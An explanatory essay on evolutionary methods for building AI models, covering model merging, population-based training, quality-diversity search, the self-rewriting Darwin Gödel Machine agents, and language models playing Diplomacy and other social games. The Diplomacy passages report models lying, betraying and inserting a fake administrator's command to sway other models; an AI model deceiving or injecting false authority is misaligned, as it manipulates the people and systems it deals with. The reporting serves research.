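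The best recipe produced a model that scored 52.0 per cent on the 250 test problems, compared with 30.0 for the best parent and 43.2 for the best fine-tuned model. Adding layer stacking raised the score to 55.2 per cent. The merged model also averaged 70.5 on tests of general Japanese, higher than any parent. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in January 2025, according to a later addition to Sakana AI's (2024) announcement.

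The comparison slightly overstates how much merging improved maths, because an answer counted as correct only if the reasoning was in Japanese. A maths parent that solved a problem in English scored nothing for it, so some of the gain came from switching language. The search for a good merging recipe still clearly helped, since the same method with standard settings scored 35.2, almost 17 points lower. In a slightly modified version of the search, adding eight irrelevant parents, such as a German model and a biomedical one, lowered the score from 50.0 to 40.8.

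The recipe evolved here consisted of six numbers, and other search methods can handle a problem of that size. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings to try next, finds competitive merges with far fewer trials, particularly when only the mixing proportions need choosing. Evolution may be more useful for more complicated recipes. For instance, in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) also evolve the points at which to divide the parents' weights before mixing them.

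In CycleQD, Kuroki and colleagues bred the models themselves, starting with their specialists in programming, databases and operating systems. In each of 1,200 generations, the program drew two parents from an archive, merged them, mutated the child and tested it on all three kinds of task. It kept the child if no stored model with a similar mix of abilities did better. The parents' contributions were random, but the settings nearly always kept each one between 47 and 53 per cent, so most of the novelty had to come from mutation and the choice of parents.

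Finally, the researchers merged the best models from CycleQD's three archives into one. The merged model averaged 52.4 per cent over the three kinds of task, compared with 51.6 for another evolutionary merging method (its closest rival), 47.0 for a model fine-tuned on all the data together, and 45.6 for the best specialist. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that was already dated by then, averaged 53.7. The merged model did slightly worse than the database specialist on database tasks.

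The type of mutation made a larger difference. In an earlier version of the system, the average was 49.4 without mutation, 48.5 with random noise and 51.7 with the singular-value method. Random noise was worse than no mutation, which fits Kruijssen's finding that mutation helps only at the right rate and, probably, in the right directions.

CycleQD took about 410 hours on one high-end graphics processor, not counting the training of the specialists. Fine-tuning one model on all the data took about 200 hours. Most of the extra time was spent testing models on agent tasks. Making variants of existing models takes so little computing that testing them often takes more.

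Each experiment ended by choosing or building a single model, and the scores measure only that model. The scores are good evidence that a developer can breed a better generalist from specialists, but they don't show that keeping the whole population is useful.

### Training from scratch, and evolution inside one model

Training from scratch allows the largest differences between variants, because a developer can change the architecture, the data and the random starting weights. It is also by far the most expensive option. Akiba and colleagues estimate that the Japanese-language training of one of their parent models took more than 10,000 processor hours, even though it started from an existing English model.

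*EOE* (Chen, 2025), a preprint, uses evolution during training. Chen splits a language model's layers into several "experts" with the same structure but different weights. The largest model, a version of GPT-2 with 1.56 billion weights, becomes six experts of about 329 million weights each, with some weights shared between them. The program trains one expert at a time in the ordinary way. It then moves that expert's weights slightly towards those of the best expert so far, copies in a few of the best expert's weights and occasionally adds random noise. When training ends, it saves only the best expert.

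Training this way needed about 23 gigabytes of memory instead of 118, so it fitted on a single consumer graphics card. The smallest of three models had a lower error than the baseline, but the two larger ones did worse. The largest had an error of 3.04 compared with 2.83 for the baseline, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability about 19 per cent lower. Chen didn't test the method without its evolutionary steps, mutation and recombination, so the savings could come entirely from training a smaller network at each step.

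### Learned traits that descendants keep

An animal's offspring don't inherit what it learned. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) bases an argument on this fact. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system suddenly becomes much more capable and the methods that kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. Supporters of the idea often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards.

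Pope explains the human case by a bottleneck in inheritance. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and only slow genetic change carries over. Human culture passes some learning on to later generations. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. He calculates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution even if it preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn.

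In Pope's view, AI developers never had that bottleneck, because they use most of their computation to train a model and then keep the result. They have no vast store of discarded learning for a new method to suddenly unlock. He still thinks rapid progress is possible, for example if AI systems speed up AI research, but through a different mechanism, which we can learn little about from the human case.

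Developers discard a lot when they train each new model from scratch. Pope concedes this but argues that each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before, so reusing the old computation would add relatively little. This is even less of a problem for a population whose members are made by fine-tuning and merging, because they start with their parents' learned weights.

Pope's argument weakens analogies between evolution and AI that depend on animals losing what they learn, especially predictions of a sudden jump. Evolution is still relevant to AI, because under Lewontin's conditions selection works just as well on learned traits. It may work faster, since a learned trait, whether useful or unwanted, can pass to every descendant in one generation.

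AI descendants keep what their ancestors learned, with two exceptions. Further fine-tuning can erase that learning, as the image specialist's loss of programming ability shows. Whatever a copy works out in ordinary use is also lost, like the learning of Pope's animals, unless the developer stores it or trains on it.

Pope wrote in 2023 that the best way then known to use a fixed training budget was to train one large model rather than many smaller ones. This is a good reason to make variants from a shared base instead of training each from scratch.

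### How much variants of one base model can differ

A shared base makes the variants more alike. Variants that differ only in their instructions share all their weights, and those with small adapters share nearly all. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, but a few thousand new examples add little to the trillions of tokens the base model was trained on. Twenty variants may therefore fail on many of the same questions, and each extra spare would add less than in the earlier calculation, which assumed independent failures.

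Recombination also gives developers a reason to keep variants similar. Kuroki and colleagues merged pairs of models that specialised in outlining objects in images, such as skin lesions or leaves. Merged models tended to do better when their parents were more alike, with a correlation of 0.83. The best merged model averaged 97 per cent of its parents' scores and the worst 62 per cent. The study covered only six pairs, which is too few to establish the exact relationship. The researchers still suggested training specialists to stay similar, which would make merging easier but lose some variety.

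The number of variants in an archive can also be a misleading measure of their diversity. CycleQD produces hundreds of models, but if it only merged them, each would be the base model plus a mixture of the same three task vectors, in proportions that add up to one. Two numbers would then describe any of them, because the third proportion follows from the other two.

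## Selection that preserves variety and selection that removes it

Selection can remove variety even from a population that starts out varied, because it replaces low scorers with relatives of high scorers.

### How quickly one variant takes over

Suppose a population has 64 places, each filled by a different variant, and the best variant's share doubles every generation. After six generations, its copies fill all 64 places and the other 63 variants are gone.

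A smaller advantage has the same effect more slowly. If a variant leaves 10 per cent more offspring than the others, the ratio of its numbers to theirs grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. For the variant to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, that ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.1, or about 96 generations. The takeover is easy to miss at first, because the variant still makes up only about 6 per cent of the population after 20 generations.

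Variety declines even if all variants are equally fit. Suppose each of the 64 places in the next generation goes to the offspring of a randomly drawn parent. By chance, some parents leave several offspring and others leave none. The probability that two random draws from the population belong to different original lines falls by an average of 1/64 of its current value each generation, so it halves in about 44 generations.

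Once a single line has taken over, mutation still adds new variants, but they are all close relatives. An ability that existed only in a lost line has to arise again from scratch.

### Population-based training

Before training a neural network, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. A bad choice can ruin the run. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained 10 to 80 networks side by side with different settings and copied strong networks over weak ones. In one version, the method gave each network in the bottom 20 per cent the weights and settings of a random network from the top 20 per cent, then multiplied each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and continued training. At the end, the researchers kept only the best network.

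With 40 networks, each round of copying replaces eight. If the ranking never changed, all 40 would descend from the original top eight after four rounds.

Copying can still help workers reach a result that none of them would reach in separate training runs. In a toy problem, two workers have to bring two numbers to zero, but each can initially adjust only one of them. Alone, each gets stuck at a score of about 0.4 out of a possible 1.2. When the weaker worker regularly copies the other's numbers and slightly changes the direction in which it adjusts them, the pair reaches the maximum. Most of the gain came from the copying and only a little from the changes of direction.

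On real tasks, Jaderberg and colleagues compared population-based training with a population of the same size that had random settings and no copying. Population-based training raised the average score from 93 to 106 per cent of human performance on 15 three-dimensional game levels, and from 147 to 181 per cent on four Atari games. Populations of ten or fewer gave poorer and less reliable results. Jaderberg and colleagues explained that the method is greedy, so a small population can run out of variety and settle on a mediocre solution. Between 20 and 40 networks were enough for consistent gains.

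A larger population doesn't entirely stop selection from favoring short-term gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the training and lower it late. Lowering it early tends to raise scores quickly, so networks that do so are copied, while those that would have finished higher are replaced. This doesn't always happen, though. In machine translation, Jaderberg and colleagues' method slightly beat a heavily tuned schedule, by 22.65 to 22.30 on a standard measure of quality. But a rule that compares networks on their current scores can't protect one that is just slow to improve.

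Population-based training depends on variety but removes it as training proceeds. This is reasonable for a developer who wants one good network, but it does not produce a population of different designs.

### Evolution strategies, and offspring that are all worse than their parent

Evolution strategies use a population more briefly still. The program makes perhaps 30 offspring of one parent model by adding small random numbers to all its weights, scores them, and uses the scores to work out a single change to the parent:

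Δθ = (α/*N*) Σ *Z*ᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the parent's list of weights, α sets the size of the parent's step, *N* is the number of offspring and εᵢ is the list of random numbers for offspring *i*. The program multiplies those numbers by σ before adding them to the parent's weights, so σ sets how much the offspring differ from the parent. *Z*ᵢ is the offspring's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The parent moves towards offspring that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. The program then discards all the offspring and makes 30 new ones from the updated parent.

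The formula doesn't compare offspring with their parent, so the parent can improve even when almost none of its offspring do better than it. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* when they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on 800 small sudoku puzzles and separately on 800 arithmetic puzzles. Each run had 500 steps, with 30 offspring per step. At first, a fair share of the offspring did better than the parent. Partway through, that share fell to roughly zero and stayed there, yet the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with a second language model and with an image classifier of only 60,000 weights.

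A made-up model with two weights shows how this is possible. The parent scores 50. Raising its first weight by one would gain two points, and lowering it by one would lose two. The second weight is already at its best value, so moving it by one in either direction would lose ten points.

| Offspring | Change to first weight | Change to second weight | Score | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 42 | +1 |
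| 2 | +1 | −1 | 42 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 38 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 38 | −1 |

All four offspring are much worse than the parent. But if we multiply each change by its *Z* and add the results, the total is 4 for the first weight and 0 for the second. With α at 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5 × 4/4 = 0.5 and the second doesn't change. The new parent scores 51.

The example assumes that every offspring loses the same ten points, so that the remaining differences in score reflect the useful weight. This is nearly true of very large models. The total size of a random change to seven billion weights typically varies by less than a thousandth of a per cent. To check that the scores were still informative, the researchers tried 300 random directions at several distances from the parent. Directions that did relatively well at a short distance mostly did so at a long one too, where every offspring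 was worse than the parent.

The cancellation is far from perfect in practice. The researchers estimate that each step moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. The model still works because this leftover movement is about eleven times smaller than the random change in any one offspring. In their mathematical model, harm grows with the square of the distance, so with their settings the parent's penalty is only 1/120 of an average offspring's.

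Two further tests examined what the population contributes. In one, the program took only the best of the 30 offspring and moved the parent a short way towards it. The parent improved, but less than with the full formula, so the other 29 scores contained useful information. In the other, the researchers made the random changes smaller, so some offspring did beat the parent. Training then progressed much less, because the differences between offspring were too small to distinguish from noise in the scores.

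Cognizant, where the researchers work, warns in its AI Lab's announcement, *How Evolution Strategies Can Train Better AI Models from Worse Candidates* (2026), that selection rules which rely on "elite" candidates may discard useful information. That seems right for this method, because requiring an offspring to beat its parent before it had any influence would have stopped the sudoku run while it was still improving.

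Other researchers are less impressed with the method. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct form of evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, because almost every random change is nearly at right angles to the best direction and repeated steps can carry the model far from where it began. Dailey and colleagues agree about the geometry and found that the drift did no harm. However, they measured harm by the score on the training puzzles, which wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at other subjects, such as French or chemistry. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) concludes that the method does cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while it learns new ones.

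An evolution strategy keeps one lineage with one member. It uses the offspring to measure the search space around that member, and none of them becomes a parent. Evolution strategies are therefore not an example of a diverse population, whichever side is right about drift.

### Separate groups, and selection for novelty

A simple way to slow a takeover is to divide the population. Suppose the 64 places form four groups of 16, and variants compete only within their own group. A variant that doubles every generation fills its group in four generations, then can't spread further unless the developer moves a copy into another group, which it fills four generations later. Variety therefore lasts longer when the developer moves copies less often. But if copies move too rarely, the developer is running four small searches, and small populations are more likely to stop improving too soon.

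According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019), DeepMind and the driverless-car company Waymo evolved pedestrian-recognition software in groups. This gave unusual solutions time to develop before they had to compete with the established leaders.

Novelty search drops the score altogether. It selects variants by how much their behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours, usually measured as the average distance to a few nearest neighbours. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze. Selecting for novelty produced a robot that got out in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 when they selected robots for ending up close to the exit. A robot in a dead end with only a wall between it and the exit scores well on closeness, but the way out leads through positions that score worse.

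The maze suits novelty search unusually well because a robot can end up in only a limited number of places, and one of them is the exit. A language model can be novel in endless ways that nobody wants, such as answering in rhyme or inserting random punctuation. For most purposes, developers need a method that rewards quality as well as novelty. These are called quality-diversity methods.

### Filling a MAP-Elites grid

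MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, is the standard quality-diversity method. The developer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides each into ranges to form a grid. Each cell can hold one variant. A new variant enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the variant already there. Otherwise, the program discards it. The program can choose parents from anywhere in the grid.

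Take coding assistants, with cost per task as one feature and how often they ask the user questions as the other. Six invented variants arrive in turn:

1. P rarely asks, has a low cost and scores 60. Its cell is empty, so it enters.
2. Q rarely asks, has a high cost and scores 75. It also enters an empty cell.
3. R often asks, has a low cost and scores 45. It enters, although it has the lowest score so far.
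4. S rarely asks, has a high cost and scores 71. Q already occupies that cell with a higher score, so S is out.
5. T often asks, has a low cost and scores 52. It replaces R.
6. U often asks, has a medium cost and scores 66. It enters an empty cell.

| | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely asks | P, 60 | – | Q, 75 |
| Often asks | T, 52 | U, 66 | – |

If the developer had kept only the four highest scorers, they would have been Q, S, U and P. The grid holds T instead of S, which had the second-highest score but was too similar to Q, which scored higher. Q can have thousands of descendants without displacing T, as long as they behave like Q.

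The grid's weakness is that someone has to define it in advance. Some cells may be impossible to fill, such as an assistant that constantly asks questions and costs almost nothing. The number of cells also grows quickly as features are added. With ten ranges per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million.

### Dominated Novelty Search

Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, do without the grid. They start from the observation that a quality-diversity method is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with an extra step, which converts each raw score into a second score before selection. In MAP-Elites, the best variant in each cell keeps its raw score and all others get minus infinity. Their own conversion is:

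*f̃*ᵢ = (1/*k*) Σ *d*ᵢⱼ

The sum runs over the *k* variants nearest to *i* in behaviour among those with a higher raw score than *i*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between *i* and *j*. If fewer than *k* variants score higher, the formula averages over those that do. If none score higher, *i* is assigned infinity, so the best variant always survives.

Suppose each variant's behaviour is a point with two coordinates and *k* is 2.

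| Variant | Raw score | Behaviour | Distances to higher scorers | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | (2, 2) | none | ∞ |
| Y | 75 | (2, 3) | 1 to X | 1 |
| Z | 50 | (6, 5) | 5 to X, 4.47 to Y | 4.74 |

If there is room for two, X and Z survive. Selection removes Y, even though Y scored 25 points more than Z, because it is nearly the same as X and slightly worse. Y could survive by scoring above 80 or by behaving less like X.

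In tests on simulated robots, with ten runs of each method, the method found a better and more varied set of solutions than MAP-Elites on two of three walking tasks. The two did about equally well on the third, where the robots faced no obstacles and MAP-Elites' grid fitted the possible behaviours well. The method also beat MAP-Elites on all the maze tasks, where each robot's behaviour was described by points along its path, in some cases dozens of them.

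The formula sets no minimum quality. If Z had scored 5 instead of 50, its converted score would still be 4.74, and it would still displace Y. A developer who wants useful variants might need to add a minimum score. Both methods also depend on the choice of features. For a walking robot, the researchers used how often each foot touches the ground, which is easy to measure. Language models have no equally obvious feature. CycleQD sorted models by their task scores, so two models that differed only in honesty would have competed for the same place.

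### Weaker variants as ancestors

Keeping a weak variant such as T or Z takes up a place in the population that a higher-scoring one could have. But weak variants can serve as backups if conditions change, and even if conditions stay the same, they may have descendants that are better than anything the current top scorers can produce.

Stanley came to this view through Picbreeder, a website on which visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. He was breeding an alien face when its eyes began to look like wheels, and a few generations later he had a picture of a sports car. When he traced the ancestry of other striking pictures on the site, he found that nearly all had descended from pictures that looked completely different. He doubted he would have found the car if he had set out to breed one.

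The family trees show that the ancestors of good pictures often looked unpromising, but not that those ancestors were necessary. Someone who selected for cars from the start might have reached one through different pictures. The site's records can't rule this out, because they cover only the selections people made.

Keeping a lower-scoring agent can help when an improvement needs two changes that each lower the score on their own. Suppose a coding agent scores 60 and would score 75 with two changes, one that makes it attempt each task several times and one that picks the best attempt. Either change alone wastes time and lowers the score to 55. If each change turns up in one mutation out of 100, both turn up together in one out of 10,000, so a developer who mutates only the best agent needs about 10,000 tries. A developer who keeps an agent with one of the changes needs about 150 tries, 50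 to get either change and 100 to get the other, provided that every try starts from the right parent.

The proviso matters because the developer doesn't know which weak variant is the promising one. If the archive holds 20 variants and the program picks parents at random, each stage takes 20 times as many tries, and the total rises to 3,000. With 100 variants the total is 15,000, which is worse than ignoring the weak ones. Keeping weaker variants helps only if the program can choose well among them or the archive is fairly small.

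### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of this idea on AI agents. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues tested each rewrite on programming tasks instead.

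The system started with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a new agent.
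4. The program tests the new agent. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive for good, whatever its score.

The weights of the language model never changed, so the variants differed only in the code around it.

Parent selection favours high scorers but gives every agent a chance. An agent's weight in the draw is *s* × *h*, where *s* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(*a* − 0.5))), *a* is the share of tasks it solved, and *h* = 1/(1 + *n*), with *n* the number of its working children. An agent that solved half its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solved 30 per cent but has no children has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

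On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the score rose from 20.0 per cent for the first agent to 50.0 per cent for the best one. The best open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0 per cent on those tasks with the same language model. On a sample of 50 exercises from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. On the full set, the first agent scored 14.2 per cent and the best one 30.7. Part of the drop from 38.0 to 30.7 is probably luck, because the program selected the agent for its high score on the sample.

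The successful changes were the kind a programmer might make. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage without rewriting the file, and to try again if an attempt had altered only the tests. When both ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent and the first agent scored 19.0. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well, beating the first agent by only about one point with two models other than the one used in its evolution.

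Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive barely improved. This is weaker evidence for the value of variety than it seems, because that version had to build on its latest agent even when the last change had made it worse. Keeping a backup of the best agent so far would avoid this problem without a diverse archive.

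The fairer comparison is with the version that always modifies the best agent. The full system scored about ten points higher than that version on SWE-bench and eight points higher on Polyglot. The Polyglot gap is only four tasks, but three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so variation between runs alone is unlikely to explain it unless the other version's results vary much more.

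A full run on SWE-bench also cost more, at about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for runs without the archive or with the first agent making all the modifications. Part of the difference was probably because more of the full system's agents worked (51 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent in both cheaper versions) and so went on to the longer tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls, but they didn't test whether the cheaper versions would catch up if given the same budget.

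Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. Such dips would be expected if the ancestor argument is right. But most agents were tested on only 60 tasks, and the same agent can score differently when retested, so a small dip may be measurement error.

Together, the results are moderate evidence that letting weaker agents have offspring helps. They are weaker evidence that diversity in the MAP-Elites sense helps, because the program never measured whether two agents behaved differently. It instead protected lineages with few offspring, which takes less computation but may not always produce different behaviour.

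The absolute scores are less informative now than when they were published. SWE-bench Verified is no longer a trusted measure of coding ability. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that, among 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rates the benchmark "Flawed". When Zhang and colleagues wrote, the leading models on Polyglot were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which are now several generations old. Comparisons between versions of the system are more reliable than the scores, since all the versions used the same language models and faced the same faulty tests.

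Later systems change how the program chooses parents or what it may rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent and all its descendants (its clade) are. This addresses the problem of picking the promising weak variant out of 100, although an agent needs some descendants before anyone can judge it this way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents couldn't alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a newer system called Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable.

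### AlphaEvolve and AlphaStar

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models in evolutionary search. The models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the result, and good programs become starting points for further changes. The program evolves, for example an algorithm for a mathematical problem, while the language models that write it stay the same. AlphaEvolve's successes are therefore evidence that evolution can find good programs, but they provide little evidence about whether a developer should keep a population of varied models. The Darwin Gödel Machine is somewhat more relevant to that question because the programs it evolves are themselves AI agents.

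AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine use variety to find one very good result. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, needed variety in the result as well. StarCraft resembles rock-paper-scissors in that every strategy loses to some other. If all the copies of a player choose rock, an opponent who has noticed this can win every game by choosing paper. If a third of the players choose each move, an opponent who doesn't know which move is coming can expect to win only a third of the games, whatever they play.

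Max Jaderberg, who also worked on AlphaStar, told Quanta Magazine that its early agents were very good on average, but the team could always train another agent to exploit their weaknesses. DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents that played against one another and encouraged them to develop different strategies. AlphaStar beat each of two professionals five games to none, using five agents the team had picked so that no single strategy would defeat them all. A later version ranked among the top 0.2 per cent of active players on a popular gaming platform.

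Competition alone might not have kept that variety. If most of a population plays rock, paper wins and spreads, and then scissors does. By the time rock would be useful again, there may be no rock players left.

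## Specialists and generalists: programming and diplomacy

AlphaStar's league needed variety because an opponent could exploit any single strategy. Most work involves no such opponent, but variety may still help. A developer who wants software written and contracts negotiated may do better with two different systems than with copies of one, if the best system for programming isn't also the best for negotiating.

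A specialist is much better at some tasks than at others, and a generalist is about equally good at all of them. Researchers use "specialist" or "expert" for several very different arrangements. A developer can fine-tune one variant on code and another on records of negotiations, which gives them different weights. A developer can also run a single model under two sets of standing instructions, one for a programmer and one for a diplomat, which creates two variants with identical weights.

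A mixture-of-experts model counts as one variant, however many experts it contains. The experts are alternative blocks of weights within some layers of a single network. For each token, a small component called a router picks a few experts to run, which saves computation. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion weights but uses only about 22 billion for any one token. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, usually without assigning any expert a subject, and an expert cut out of the network can't answer a question by itself. The developer therefore can't breed from one expert and drop another in the way this approach requires.

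### When a programmer and a diplomat beat a generalist

Suppose three variants have these invented scores, and half of the work is programming and half is diplomacy.

| Variant | Programming | Diplomacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| B | 45 | 85 | 65 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A developer who can keep only one variant would copy C. A developer who keeps A and B and sends every task to the right one gets an average of (90 + 85)/2 = 87.5. If every task goes to the wrong one, the average is (45 + 40)/2 = 42.5. When a share *r* of tasks reaches the right variant, the average is 42.5 + 45*r*. This exceeds C's 70 only if *r* is above 27.5/45, or about 61 per cent. Sending tasks at random averages 65, less than C's 70.

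Telling a programming task from a diplomatic one is easy, so a threshold of 61 per cent seems low. It would be harder to reach if the specialists were, say, two programmers with different strengths, because the developer might not know which one suits a task until both have tried it.

The results also depend on the mix of work. C is the best single variant only when programming makes up between 37.5 and 60 per cent of the work. If programming makes up 90 per cent, copies of A average 85, and adding B with perfect sorting raises the average only to 89.5.

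Some jobs need both skills, such as agreeing with a client on what a program should do and then writing it. If we treat the scores as chances of success and the two parts as independent, C completes 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of these jobs, A 36 per cent and B 38 per cent. If B negotiates and A programs, they complete 76.5 per cent, provided nothing goes wrong in the handover. They still complete more jobs than C if more than about 64 per cent of handovers succeed.

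The example also holds C's scores fixed. If the developer spent the budget for A and B on one generalist and it scored 88 on both kinds of work, the specialists would lose even with perfect sorting. The case for specialists is therefore much stronger if training a model to program makes it worse at diplomacy.

### Whether the two skills conflict

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can make it worse at another. Kuroki and colleagues' operating-systems specialist, for example, failed at database tasks. The damage probably came from narrow training data rather than a basic incompatibility between the skills, because merging the specialists produced a model that did better on average than any of them.

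Programming and negotiation might conflict more than two kinds of computing do. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning one base model on code and comparing how well it negotiates before and after. Agent Island, a game devised by Murphy, a researcher at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, provides indirect evidence. Seven models negotiate in private, argue in public and vote one another out over five rounds, and the eliminated players help choose the winner. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models, according to takoekino.pro's *ИИ-модели плетут интриги, предают и выживают друг друга в игре* (2026), a Russian-language news report. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 came first with a skill rating of 5.64. GPT-5.2, an older general model, had 3.10, and GPT-5.3-codex, which OpenAI built for programming, had 2.86.

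The programming model was thus slightly worse than a general model from about the same time. We would expect this if training for code slightly weakened social skills, but takoekino.pro gives no margins of error, and the two models may differ in other ways. Any such effect is small compared with the 2.54 points that separate GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.5. The ratings also partly depend on who voted, since models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer.

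Instructions can also make a programming model much better at a social game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play the board game Diplomacy. One was Devstral-Small, which the French company Mistral built for software engineering. It won three games out of ten with simple instructions, but when the instructions strongly urged it to attack, it won nine out of ten and captured nearly twice as much territory. Its weights were the same in both cases, so it must already have been able to play much better than it did with the simple instructions.

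### Cicero, and the general models that followed

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and try to capture cities and regions called supply centres. Players talk, then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) explains that luck plays no part in fights: each unit has a strength of one, and each supporting unit adds one. Players often need an ally's support to win a fight, but nothing forces the ally to keep its promise.

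In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a system built specifically to play the full game of Diplomacy. It combined a language model of 2.7 billion weights with a separate planning program, and its training relied heavily on records of human games. It played at a human level. According to the Manifold prediction market question *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its opponents.

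Cicero's success as a specialised diplomat may have come mainly from better strategy, not better communication. Duffy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that reached this conclusion. Specialised training also led Meta's Diplodocus, built for a version of the game without talking, to strong strategies that experts had avoided. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) how Diplodocus often gave up areas that people would consider vital and pushed into places that were easier to defend. Zijlstra suspected that experienced players, himself included, could improve their average results by copying this, though he hated the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise do very well in.

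Later Diplomacy systems still needed training on the game. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model and tested it against Cicero in games without negotiation. Duffy and colleagues did without this training. Their program describes the board in words, lists the legal moves and lets any language model negotiate and give orders. They compared 13 models by having each play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. A model's score was the year it survived to plus its number of supply centres, with a bonus for winning early.

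Larger models generally did better. Scores correlated at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, which suggests that much of the skill came with general ability. The models still gave invalid orders 6 to 14 per cent of the time.

Comparing the two best players, OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2, with and without negotiation partly separates strategic skill from negotiating skill. Without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With negotiation, it won by only 0.65, a lead that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that good relations might hold a player back by making it reluctant to take land from its allies, and o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even when it had a large army. A better diplomat, in the ordinary sense, may therefore do worse in the game than a ruthless one. Every, which ran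 its own contest, reports that the models that did best in it learned to lie and betray.

Success against models may also be a poor guide to success against people. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues told a model playing Turkey to win over six hostile powers, all run by another small Mistral model. Lying and apologising worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness. But inserting a fake administrator's command into the message worked about as often as the best of these tactics, and improved relations more than twice as much. A human player would probably find such a message odd.

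General models now play other social games without a purpose-built system. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had them play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to avoid detection. He was impressed by their joint schemes and improvised bluffs but saw limits in their long-term planning. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reports that general chatbots in simulated international crises could model their opponents' thinking but often escalated. It adds that the scenarios were extreme and the researchers didn't use the top versions of the models.

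These experiments show that a developer no longer needs a purpose-built system to get a competent negotiator. They don't establish that general models play better than Cicero, because no experiment tested a general model against Cicero in the full game or against a table of human players.

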